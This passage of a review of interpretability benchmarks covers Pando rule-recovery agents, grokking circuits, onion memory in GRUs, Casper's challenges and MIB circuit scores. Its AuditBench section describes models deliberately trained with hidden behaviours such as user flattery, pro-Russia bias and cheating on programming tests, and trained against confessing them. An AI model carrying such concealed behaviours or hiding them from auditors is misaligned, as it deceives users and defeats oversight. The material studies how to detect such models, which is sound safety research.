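| Circuit tracer | 92.3 (8) | 79.2 (8) | 65.0 (4) | 57.2 (6.5) |

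The agent with relevance patching outscored the agent without a tool by about 2 points at depth 1, 6 at depths 2 and 3, and 4 at depth 4. The lead at depth 1 was small because even the agent without a tool was nearly perfect. At depth 4, the agents scored close to a baseline that copies the answer of the most similar example. That baseline scored 59.0 percent, more than every agent except the one with relevance patching.

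Relevance patching was still useful at depth 4, but mostly for finding the right fields. Zhong and colleagues used the F1 score to compare the fields in each written rule with those in the tree. The agent scored 56.7 percent with relevance patching and 34.0 percent without a tool, a much larger gap than in accuracy. A tree of depth 4 has 15 tests, and ten examples are too few to work out all their thresholds even when the fields are known.

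The following Spearman rank correlations are this report's own calculations from the averages in the table. Between depths 1 and 2, ρ is 0.75 after correcting for the tie, and a random ordering of the eight agents would give a correlation at least that high about 2 percent of the time. Between depths 1 and 3, ρ is −0.04, and between depths 1 and 4 it is 0.50.

These figures are not robust. At depth 3, the six lowest agents are within 2.2 points of one another, and their 90 percent confidence intervals extend more than 3 points either way, so their order is mostly noise. The intervals overstate the uncertainty somewhat, because every agent worked on the same models. Prefill's fall from first to seventh accounts for much of the change, and excluding Prefill raises ρ between depths 1 and 3 to 0.34. The correlation is higher at depth 4 than at depth 3, which also suggests that chance plays a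 large part.

The two gradient-based tools are the exception. They tied for second place at depth 1 and took the first two places at every other depth, with one tie. The easiest trees therefore helped identify the best tools, but there was little reason to trust that result because the tools' lead at depth 1 was within the margin of error. Results on the easiest trees didn't help rank the other tools.

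### Depth and nonlinearity

A deeper tree isn't necessarily more nonlinear. Zhong and colleagues chose tests that split the inputs roughly in half, and leaf labels that made between 40 and 60 percent of the answers yes. If a depth-2 tree splits the inputs exactly in half each time, each of its four leaves covers a quarter of them, so two leaves must be labelled yes. Of the six ways to choose those two leaves, two depend only on the first field, two depend only on the second, and the other two are XOR and its negation. AND is not one of the six because it would make only a quarter of the answers yes.

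A depth-2 rule is therefore likely to be either a single test or close to XOR, although trees with different thresholds on their two branches can fall between the two. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) checked the car-buying trees by finding the best single-field rule.

| Depth | Average accuracy of the best one-field rule | Trees that reduce to one field |
|---|---|---|
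| 1 | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| 2 | 82.8% | 10 of 20 |
| 3 | 80.3% | 2 of 20 |
| 4 | 70.5% | 0 of 20 |

The ten depth-2 trees that need both fields average about 66 percent, which is lower than the average at depth 3 or 4. Depth 2 therefore probably includes some of the most nonlinear rules in the benchmark as well as some of the simplest. Comparing tools on these two groups separately would test nonlinear composition better than comparing them across depths.

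The evidence suggests that gradient-based tools would do relatively well on such a test, because they seem to depend less on the rule being simple. Among trees of the same depth, every agent did better on those that a single field approximates well, but this correlation was weaker for the agents with gradients or relevance patching (about 0.6) than for the other language-model agents (0.72 to 0.78).

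### Why gradients tracked the decision

To look for the reason, Zhong and colleagues used each tool to score each of the five two-valued fields in the 80 car-buying models trained without explanations, then measured what the scores depend on. The table shows how much of the variation in the scores comes from which field is scored, and how much more comes from whether that field is in the model's rule.

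| Tool | Which field it is | Whether it is in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3% | 56% |
| Gradient | 5% | 19% |
| Logit lens | 47% | 2% |
| SAE features, most active | 10% | 2% |
| SAE features, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.1% |

A model has to represent a car's brand to process the description, whether or not brand affects its decision. A tool that lists what a model represents will therefore give much the same output for every model. Training on a particular tree changes how the decision responds to each field, and a gradient measures that response.

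The way Zhong and colleagues computed the scores also suits XOR. A field's effect on XOR changes sign, so signed gradients could cancel when averaged over examples. Their tools avoid this by using only the size of each gradient. The scores can show that two fields matter, but not that they combine as XOR rather than as a sum, so GPT-5.1 has to infer that from the examples.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other tools. The logit lens score for a field was the logit of the field's name, such as "brand", so it didn't count tokens like "BMW". The SAE score counted only features whose descriptions mention the field, and the descriptions of features ranked by gradient almost never did. The low SAE scores may therefore partly reflect the descriptions rather than the features. The analysis didn't include circuit tracing, so there is less direct evidence on why that tool failed.

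Poor presentation of the results is a less likely explanation. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, a coding agent, spend about 25 hours trying to improve the method. It tested 78 variants, including ones with SAE features, attention weights and hidden states. The best was 1 to 2 points more accurate than relevance patching, a difference mostly within the margin of error, and the agent found no new source of useful information.

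Pando is also easy in a way that favours gradients, because every field appears explicitly in the description and token scores therefore translate directly into field scores. Gradients might help less with a rule about something the text only implies.

### Retraining the models to stay closer to the original

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can damage a model in ways unrelated to the rule. Wang and colleagues found that the 80 car-buying models scored 14 percent lower than the original Gemma on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality. A language-model judge could tell their written reasoning from the original's about 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The drop in chat quality grew from 10 percent at depth 1 to 20 percent at depth 4, so Pando's deeper models have more damage as well as harder rules.

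Wang and colleagues then trained new models on the same 80 trees with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. These models followed their trees just as accurately and lost only 5 to 8 percent on MT-Bench. The judge's accuracy fell to between 53 and 58 percent.

Wang and colleagues compared each original model with its retrained version, which follows the same rule, because comparing tool scores with model quality across different trees would have been misleading. Simpler rules are easier to recover and also damage a model less when it learns them. Even the agent without a tool, which never interacts with the model, did better on the more capable models. The researchers repeated each test five times because results can vary a lot between runs. On one depth-3 model, five runs with relevance patching gave accuracies from 47 to 87 percent.

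The logit lens improved most on the models that regained the most general knowledge and chat quality. Changes in the four measures of how close a model was to the original explained 25 percent of the variation in the logit lens's gains, beyond what depth explained (p = 0.0002). They also explained 16 percent for the circuit tracer, but that result depended on individual models. For SAE features, they explained 9 percent, which was not statistically significant.

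For example, one depth-3 model's rule depends mainly on the car's brand, and the model rejects most BMWs. The ten examples included six rejected BMWs and two accepted ones. For the rejected BMWs, "BMW" appeared among the logit lens's ten highest-scoring tokens 13 times across all layers in the original model and 64 times in the retrained one. For the accepted BMWs, it disappeared from the top 50 after retraining. GPT-5.1 wrote a rule based only on price in four of five runs when given the original model's output. When given the retrained model's output, it included brand in four of five runs, and typical accuracy rose from 56 to 76 percent.

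### Whether failure on Pando carries over to harder settings

Zhong and colleagues argue that real audits are at least as hard as Pando, so methods that struggle on it are unlikely to succeed on harder problems. This assumes that Pando poses no difficulties that real audits lack, but damage from fine-tuning may be one. A widely used model presumably has its capabilities intact, so it could be harder to audit in most respects but easier to audit with the logit lens.

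Pando included a check that might have ruled this out. Zhong and colleagues mixed general text or chat data into the training of some models to preserve their original representations, and the tools that don't use gradients still did no better than no tool. But the mixing evidently didn't keep the models close to the original. In a small sample of these models, Wang and colleagues found that MT-Bench scores fell by 19 to 38 percent, more than without mixing, and the judge recognised the models' reasoning almost every time.

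The retraining results weaken the lower-bound argument for the logit lens without refuting it. They show which models gained, but the correlation would be the same if the average gain were zero, so they don't establish that the logit lens is better than no tool. Wang and colleagues also describe the relationship as correlational. For SAE features, the retraining gives little reason to think that damage caused the failure.

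Interpretability tools can also do worse on models trained in more natural ways. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines whenever the subject is military. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The most realistic method, which worked the quirk into the data for a normal stage of training, gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for two tools in nearly every comparison. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The other steers the model by adding a vector to its activations.

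The quirk was also hard to detect in models that learned it by imitating another model's answers. Activation oracles identified it 16 percent of the time in these models, compared with an average of 41 percent in models trained directly and 11 percent in those trained by the most realistic method. When the imitated model had learned the quirk through DPO, the rate was about 6 percent. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the unusual style of the direct training data leaves a trace that makes the quirk easier to find.

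These results seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, but the two studies applied their tools to different things. Szablewski and colleagues mostly applied theirs to the difference between a model's activations and those of the model it was fine-tuned from. Wang and colleagues reran the logit lens on both the activations and the differences for 19 of these models. On a model's own activations, the lens's score had a correlation of 0.76 with the model's general knowledge. On the differences, the correlation was 0.16, too small to distinguish from zero in such a small sample. A plausible explanation is that gentler training leaves smaller differences but keeps the model's own activations easier to read.

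Wang and colleagues trained 163 medical models to let a patient's race, gender or age bias their answers, then examined them with the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for changes between layers. In more capable models, the lens revealed more about a race bias but less about a gender bias, though they measured capability by medical accuracy for race and by chat quality for gender.

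### When an agent has to search

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested agents that choose which inputs to examine and whether to use a tool, which the agent in Pando cannot do. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model from Meta, to produce 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, two models learned it from example conversations and two from invented documents describing it. One model in each pair then had mild training against confessing, and the other had stronger training that also penalised confessions.

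An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 chats with a model, with or without one extra tool, then makes ten guesses. The audit succeeds if any guess is right. With chat alone, the audit succeeded 35.5 percent of the time.

Tools that read or change activations helped only on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and then mildly trained against confessing. The tools raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations and given the same mild training. With the stronger training against confessing, they lowered success by 3.5 points on models trained on documents and 3.8 points on models trained on conversations. A developer who tested the tools only on the easiest models would have concluded that they help.

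However, part of the reversal may come from how the tools were tuned. Sheshadri and colleagues developed them on 12 of the models, all with the mild training, so the settings may suit those models better.

They also had two cheaper ways to score a tool without running a full audit. One gives all of a tool's output to a language model and asks for ten guesses. The other measures how often a single piece of output is strong evidence of the behaviour. Neither reliably predicted whether the tool would help the investigator, and Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They give three reasons for it:

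- The investigator underuses tools. It never used text completion, which lets the model continue raw text outside the chat format, in two thirds of the audits that offered it.
- Some tools mislead it. Steering a model towards honesty often made the model admit to faults it didn't have, and success fell to 22.3 percent.
- Evidence doesn't always lead to the right guess. On a model that cheats on programming tests, SAE features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code.

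The low-compute scores and the audits also used different inputs. For SAEs, the scores used activations on a single question, "What is your goal?", while the investigator received features from 50 prompts. Some of the gap may therefore come from the difference in inputs rather than from how the investigator used the tool.

Something similar happened in Pando, where the agent couldn't ignore the tool. Relevance patching raised the F1 score for finding the right fields by 16.8 points on average, but raised accuracy by only 4.7 points. In AuditBench, the largest improvement came from changing how the investigator used a tool. When a second language model wrote many varied prompts for text completion and ran them all at once, success rose from about 35 percent to 58 percent, the best result for any tool.

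## Case studies of small networks that learned nonlinear functions

Some networks, unlike the models in Pando and AuditBench, are small enough that people can try to work out the whole mechanism by hand. Several teams have tried this on networks that learned tasks a weighted sum of the inputs can't solve.

### Addition on a clock face

The best-studied task is modular addition (XOR is addition modulo 2). In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised the training pairs, but it took around 10,000 passes through the data to learn to add pairs it hadn't seen. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

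The network receives each number as a token with its own vector, and nothing tells it that 5 comes after 4. Nanda and colleagues found that training had arranged the vectors in circles, with the number a at the angle wa. Here w = 2πk/113, and the network used five values of k. Its attention and MLP layers then combined the two inputs according to the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

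sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The output layer gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

An ordinary clock face has 12 numbers, 30° apart. To add 4 and 11, start with their angles, 120° and 330°:

cos: (−1/2)(√3/2) − (√3/2)(−1/2) = 0

sin: (√3/2)(√3/2) + (−1/2)(−1/2) = 1

The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, or 3 o'clock, and 15 is 3 modulo 12. The candidate 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9 scores −1. With 113 numbers, the second-highest score on any one circle is 0.998. But different candidates come second on different circles, so adding the scores from five circles widens the gap between the correct answer and the others. With two numbers, the sines are all zero and the cosines are 1 and −1, so the first identity reduces to the product of two signs, which is XOR.

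A sum of five such cosine scores explained 95 percent of the variance in the network's logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits reduced performance, while removing all the others improved it. Replacing the logits with the fitted formula also improved performance, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula peaks at the right answer and could do well even when fitted to a network that used a different algorithm.

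### A second algorithm with the same circles

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. In one of them, they fixed the attention so that it gave both inputs equal weight. This network still represented the numbers as points on circles, but it used the midpoint between the two input points instead of adding their angles.

On the clock face, the midpoint between 4 and 11 lies in the direction 45° from the centre. Doubling this angle gives 90°, which is 3 o'clock again. (Halfway between 120° and 330° is 225°, the opposite direction, but doubling that gives 450°, which is also 90°.) This method needs only absolute values, which ReLU layers compute easily, while the first one needs products. Zhong and colleagues call the two algorithms the Pizza and the Clock. Their scores for a candidate c are

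Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.26 for 4 and 11 but 0.97 for 1 and 2, which also add up to 3. For numbers directly opposite each other on the circle, it is zero, and the algorithm can't compute the sum. Networks compensate by using several circles. In the network with fixed attention, one circle gave 33 percent accuracy and three gave 91 percent.

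When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in that network, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula explained 75 percent. A researcher who tested only the Clock formula might have accepted it. Plotting the number vectors would not have revealed the mistake, since both algorithms use circles.

As Zhong and colleagues raised the strength of attention, networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock algorithm. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34 percent of the one-layer networks had circular number vectors, and only 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers did. The experiment varied attention deliberately and used a strict definition of "circular", so these figures don't describe ordinary training. Still, the results show that a correct explanation of one network may not apply to another that solves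 the same task equally well.

### Multiplication and the choice of coordinates

Researchers who applied the same Fourier analysis to modular multiplication found many frequencies instead of a handful, which suggested that the network had learned a different, less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the problem was in the analysis rather than the network.

Multiplication turns into addition if each number is written as a power. The powers of 3 modulo 7 are:

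| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

A one-layer transformer trained to multiply modulo 113 does so by adding exponents on a circle. The same method works modulo 7, where 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵, so their product is 3⁸. Exponents wrap around at 6, so this equals 3², or 2, which matches 30 modulo 7. In the transformer, Fourier analysis finds only a few frequencies once the numbers are ordered by exponent.

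The network receives numbers only as arbitrary tokens, so multiplying non-zero numbers modulo 113 is the same task for it as adding modulo 112 with the tokens renamed. The analysis worked on addition but gave misleading results on multiplication because it depended on listing the numbers in their usual order, which suits addition. Its success on addition was therefore no evidence that researchers would find the right order for another task.

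*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) tries to use the Fourier account to skip the long memorisation phase, either by constraining the geometry of a network's vectors or by forcing the network to treat the two inputs symmetrically. This tests the account differently from removing frequencies, but a constraint could speed up learning regardless of how an unconstrained network solves the task.

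Researchers have also tested new methods on modular arithmetic. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) slightly perturb a network's weights many times and measure whether its errors on two inputs rise and fall together. Before applying the method to a network trained on ImageNet, they tested it on a transformer trained on both addition and division modulo 97. It separated the inputs into a cluster for each task, plus a small one for zero divided by something. But the two tasks used separate sets of tokens, so a null baseline that grouped inputs by their tokens would have separated them perfectly. Sorting the inputs was therefore easy even though the network's computation was nonlinear. Adam and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know whether the network used separate mechanisms for the two tasks.

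### Two explanations of the same networks

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. Another example is the set of 120 ways to reorder five objects. Doing two reorderings in a row is equivalent to doing a single reordering, and the result depends on which of the two comes first. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to output this result.

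They concluded that the networks used a generalised Clock. In their account, the network represents each reordering a as a matrix ρ(a), multiplies the matrices for the two inputs, and gives each candidate answer c the score

tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when c is the correct answer. If the matrices are rotations of a circle, it equals 2cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the Clock formula doubled. In their main network, scores from two kinds of matrix explained 85 percent of the variance in the logits.

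In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. In their account, a typical neuron checks one fact about the result, such as whether object 1 ends up in position 5. Each input contributes a number to the neuron, and the two numbers cancel if and only if the fact is true. Twenty-five such facts are enough to identify any reordering of five objects. The reorderings that share such a fact form a coset, which gives the explanation its name.

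The two teams agreed on the easiest part of the mechanism. Every reordering is either even or odd, depending on how many swaps it takes, and the combination of two is odd when exactly one of them is odd, which is XOR. If s is +1 for even and −1 for odd, a pair of neurons can compute this as |s(a) − s(b)|, which is 0 for an even result and 2 for an odd one. The teams disagreed about the part that uses four-dimensional matrices, which contributes far more to the network's performance.

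Stander and colleagues tested their coset account by altering 128 networks. Swapping the vectors of the first and second inputs reduced accuracy to 1 percent. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced it to zero, but reversing both left it at 100 percent. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value slightly improved the networks, which the coset account predicts and the matrix account does not.

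### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had missed how the neurons work together. The matrices permute a small set of vectors. For reorderings of four objects, the vectors can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and for five objects, five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Each neuron handles one pair of vectors, and the network needs neurons for all the pairs.

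This also explains why the networks learned one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The smallest set of vectors for the first kind has 5 members and so needs 25 neurons, while the smallest for the second has 10 and needs 100.

To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues used a technique that *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) had developed on networks that find the largest of several numbers. If an explanation is good, it should help to prove how accurate the network is in less time than it takes to test every input. The proof has four steps:

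1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each input, find how far its score for the correct answer exceeds its score for any other.
3. Calculate the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than that difference. The real network must answer these correctly.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Testing all 14,400 pairs of inputs took an average of 2.2 seconds per network, while the proof based on their own explanation took 0.75 seconds. That proof guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the networks and guaranteed nothing for roughly half. The proof based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network. They also could not build a useful proof from Chughtai and colleagues' account, which does not explain how the ReLUs multiply matrices.

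When their own proof failed, Wu and colleagues inspected the weights and often found that the network departed from their explanation. Some networks, for example, lacked neurons for certain pairs. The earlier evidence could not have revealed these departures, because all the networks Wu and colleagues examined had both the matrix and coset structures that the earlier teams reported.

A low guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, although a high one is strong evidence for it. Wu and colleagues had to translate the coset account into a program themselves, and they acknowledge that some of the worst-case assumptions they made where it left something unspecified may have been too harsh. Interventions have the opposite weakness, because an explanation can pass a series of sensible causal tests and still be wrong about the network. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues'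 interventions on a network that the coset account cannot describe, and the results went in the same direction.

Proofs may be hard to extend to larger networks. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* identifies the main obstacle as small, patternless differences between a network and the explanation of how it works. A proof has to assume that each difference does as much harm as possible, and these assumptions add up. Proving accuracy also requires an exact definition of the right answer for every input, which most language tasks lack.

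### A memory that linear methods missed

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a case where a standard linear method found nothing. The team trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), recurrent networks that read one token at a time and store their memory in a single vector, to repeat a sequence of up to nine tokens. Networks with 48 to 1,024 dimensions learned the task with 95 to 100 percent accuracy.

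Csordás and colleagues first guessed that each position in the sequence had its own linear subspace, then that each pair of neighbouring tokens did. They tested both guesses with a version of distributed alignment search (DAS), and both failed on the smallest networks. They then saw that the gates controlling how much of each new token enters the memory closed gradually over the sequence. This suggested that a token's vector has the same direction in every position, and that only the vector's magnitude shows the token's position.

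The GRU stores tokens at different scales, much as the number 7.35 stores 7, 3 and 5 in one quantity. To read the 5, you first have to subtract the 7 and the 3. Similarly, the GRU outputs the token stored at the largest scale, receives it back as its next input, and removes it from memory, so that the second token becomes the largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation.

The table shows how often editing the memory according to each guess produced the intended sequence, in percent.

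| Guess | 48 dimensions | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| A subspace for each pair of neighbours | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Position stored as size | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The networks in every column perform the same task. Someone who validated DAS on the largest network would have found it perfect and had no warning that it fails on the smallest. It probably fails there because the network has too few dimensions. With 30 possible tokens in nine positions, a separate direction for each combination requires 270 directions, far more than 64 dimensions can hold without interference. Small size alone doesn't make DAS fail, since it worked on equally small networks trained to repeat sequences without receiving their own outputs back.

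A more flexible probe, an MLP trained to read the whole sequence at once, also failed on the 64-dimensional network, while a probe that removed the tokens one by one was almost perfect. The MLP missed a fairly simple code that was there. This is the opposite of the error with the nonlinear maps of Sutter and colleagues, which found algorithms in networks that had learned nothing.

The edits based on size also worked on the largest networks, which store positions in separate subspaces. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the edits can imitate that arrangement. The success of these edits alone therefore doesn't establish how a network stores a sequence, and the case for the small networks also depends on the gates, the probes and the failure of the linear guesses.

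One counterexample refutes the view that networks store every concept linearly, but it doesn't show how common exceptions are. The onion code appeared only in small GRUs, and it suits only sequences the network recalls in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that language models may face similar pressure to save space, but they didn't test this.

### Problems set by someone else

In all these studies, the researchers chose the task themselves. Stephen Casper's *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* describes an attempt to avoid this. In early 2023, he trained two networks on secret labelling rules and challenged others to work out the mechanisms and the rules. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the first challenge and, with a reservation, the second.

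The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes. Casper's rule put an image in class 1 if it was very similar to or very different from a particular picture of a "1", and in class 0 otherwise. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, in *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges*, found that 48 of the 200 neurons in the last hidden layer detected images like the "1", 31 detected images like its negative, and the rest did nothing useful. Their proposed rule, which takes a weighted sum of the pixels and assigns a middle band of values to class 0, matched 96.2 percent of the network's answers. When they replaced each neuron's activation with one from another image that their explanation treated as equivalent, 93 to 94 percent of the answers stayed the same.

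Their rule is nearly identical to Casper's. If the pixels cᵢ of the reference picture are all 0 or 1, then the total difference between it and an image x is

Σ|xᵢ − cᵢ| = Σcᵢ − 2Σxᵢ(cᵢ − ½)

The labels were nonlinear in the inputs only because they depended on whether a single weighted sum fell within a band. Casper had also published the reference picture as a hint, and one person used it to find the rule without interpreting the network.

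The second network was a transformer that classified pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. Casper's labelling rule combined several inequalities with a remainder after division by 8. The network labelled 98.6 percent of pairs correctly, but Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found no sign of those formulas inside it. It had mostly memorised how far each number shifts the activations along two directions, and it output 1 when the total shift along both directions passed a threshold. This AND of two sums reproduced 91.5 percent of the network's outputs. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn argued that nobody could feasibly recover Casper's rule from the network, because the network had not learned it.

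Casper accepted this as a solution with a caveat. He concluded that the network had interpolated between training examples instead of learning a program, and that cherry-picked tasks have led researchers to wrongly expect programs in networks. He therefore expects little progress towards thorough explanations of realistic models. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not see the result as a failure, since they had set out to learn what the network does. They have the better argument about their own solution, because a proposed mechanism should be checked against what the network computes, not the rule that generated its labels. But Casper's warning still applies to methods that only look for tidy algorithms. Neither side could explain why the network's mistakes cluster near the curved boundaries between classes.

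The difficulty of a rule also did not reliably predict how complicated the network's solution was. Casper's second rule takes a dozen lines of code, but the network approximated it with two sums and an AND. Networks solve modular addition, which takes one line, with at least two kinds of trigonometric algorithm.

Two problems are too few to estimate how often interpretability succeeds. A method that works on 22 percent of problems would still succeed on both about one time in twenty. The studies of addition and groups have larger samples, but they count training runs on one task. Wu and colleagues could explain 45 out of 100 networks, but these were trained on the same task, so the result can't be used to estimate how many tasks their approach would work on.

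Casper's group followed up with a competition to identify triggers hidden in an image classifier. It ended in March 2024 with four successful entries, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* publishes small trained networks for others to reverse-engineer, including one that counts the distinct symbols in a list. A series like this could eventually yield a success rate across tasks if someone also records the failed attempts.

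## Tests on pretrained language models

Casper's tests and Pando used networks trained on labelling rules that the researchers knew. Nobody chose the mechanisms inside an ordinary pretrained language model, so tests on these models need another way to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

### Two tracks and four tasks

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has two tracks. One scores methods for finding circuits, and the other scores methods for finding a particular variable in a model's activations. Both tracks use four tasks:

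- indirect object identification (IOI)
- addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits
- multiple-choice questions with the answer in the prompt, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?"
- school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), which has an Easy and a Challenge set.

The team chose the first two tasks because researchers had studied them extensively and the last two because they had not. This partly addresses the criticism that researchers test interpretability methods where results are easiest to get. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, plus a six-layer transformer that the team trained to contain a known circuit for indirect object identification (IOI).

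For the circuit track, let m be the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer that would be correct on a second, counterfactual prompt. Activations from that second prompt replace everything outside the circuit. The faithfulness of a circuit C in a model N is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where ∅ is the empty circuit. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the correct answer exactly as strongly as the full model does. Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 percent of the connections to all of them, and calculate two scores from the resulting curve. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better.

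CMD gives very little weight to small circuits. Circuits with more than a tenth of the connections make up 90 percent of the range of circuit sizes, so a method can score close to 0 without finding a small circuit.

### Circuit rankings from names to science questions

Llama is the only model with results on every task. The table shows its CMD scores.

| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge |
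|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| EAP with averages | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Neuron patching with IG | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Neuron patching | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Information flow routes | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
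| Random circuits | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The path in EAP-IG runs either between the two inputs or between the two sets of activations. Neuron patching scores neurons instead of connections. The information flow routes method scores a connection by how similar two vectors are, without replacing anything.

With random circuits excluded, the Spearman correlation between the methods' ranking on IOI and their ranking on each other task is 0.93 for both arithmetic and multiple choice, 0.79 for ARC Easy and 0.82 for ARC Challenge. A random ordering of seven methods would reach 0.79 only about 2 percent of the time. The ranking on the simplest task is therefore fairly similar to the rankings on the harder ones.

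Most of this agreement comes from the gap between the four versions of EAP and the other three methods. For the two neuron methods, part of that gap comes from how MIB measures circuit size. MIB counts a whole component as all its outgoing connections and a neuron as a fraction of that, so these circuits count as large on every task. IOI is much less useful for choosing among the top methods. Three of them tie at 0.01 on IOI, but their scores on ARC Challenge range from 0.18 to 0.37. EAP with averages is the worst of the four versions of EAP on IOI but comes second on ARC Challenge.

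The agreement also depends on the score. With CPR, ρ is 0.54 between IOI and arithmetic but −0.11 between IOI and multiple choice, because the two neuron methods come first on multiple choice. CPR rewards circuits that prefer the correct answer more strongly than the model does. On IOI in Gemma, the circuits from EAP-IG with inputs had a CPR of 3.20, so on average their preference was about three times the full model's. A high CPR may be useful for finding components that help with a task, but it's weak evidence that a circuit explains the model faithfully. Some CPR results are also hard to trust. On ARC Challenge, EAP-IG with inputs scored 0.98 on the public test set and 0.31 on the private one. Each set has 586 questions, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

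Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with inputs performs best on average across both scores, though several other methods perform nearly as well. One of them, uniform gradient sampling, learns a mask over connections but needs too much memory for the larger models.

A competition later in 2025 added eight methods from three teams. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the entries matched or beat the earlier methods on many tasks, but which entry did best depended on the score. Averaging the results of four discovery methods gave the highest CPR on IOI in GPT-2, at 2.43. The entry described in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) dropped connections whose scores changed sign when the researchers resampled the data. Its CMD was at most 0.04 on IOI in all four models and 0.01 on arithmetic,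 but 0.45 on multiple choice in Llama, where plain EAP had 0.09. It did well on multiple choice in the two smaller models, so task difficulty can't fully explain the Llama result.

A method's results can differ between models even on the same task. A third entry, which scores whole paths through the network, had a CMD on IOI of 0.02 in GPT-2 and 0.57 in Qwen.

### The one circuit with a known answer

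CMD and CPR measure whether a circuit reproduces a preference between two answers. They serve as proxies because nobody knows which connections the pretrained models use. Mueller and colleagues note that they could calculate precision and recall instead if the circuit were known. Their six-layer transformer has a known circuit, so for that network they report an AUROC for how well each method separates the circuit's connections from the rest.

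| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, IOI in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
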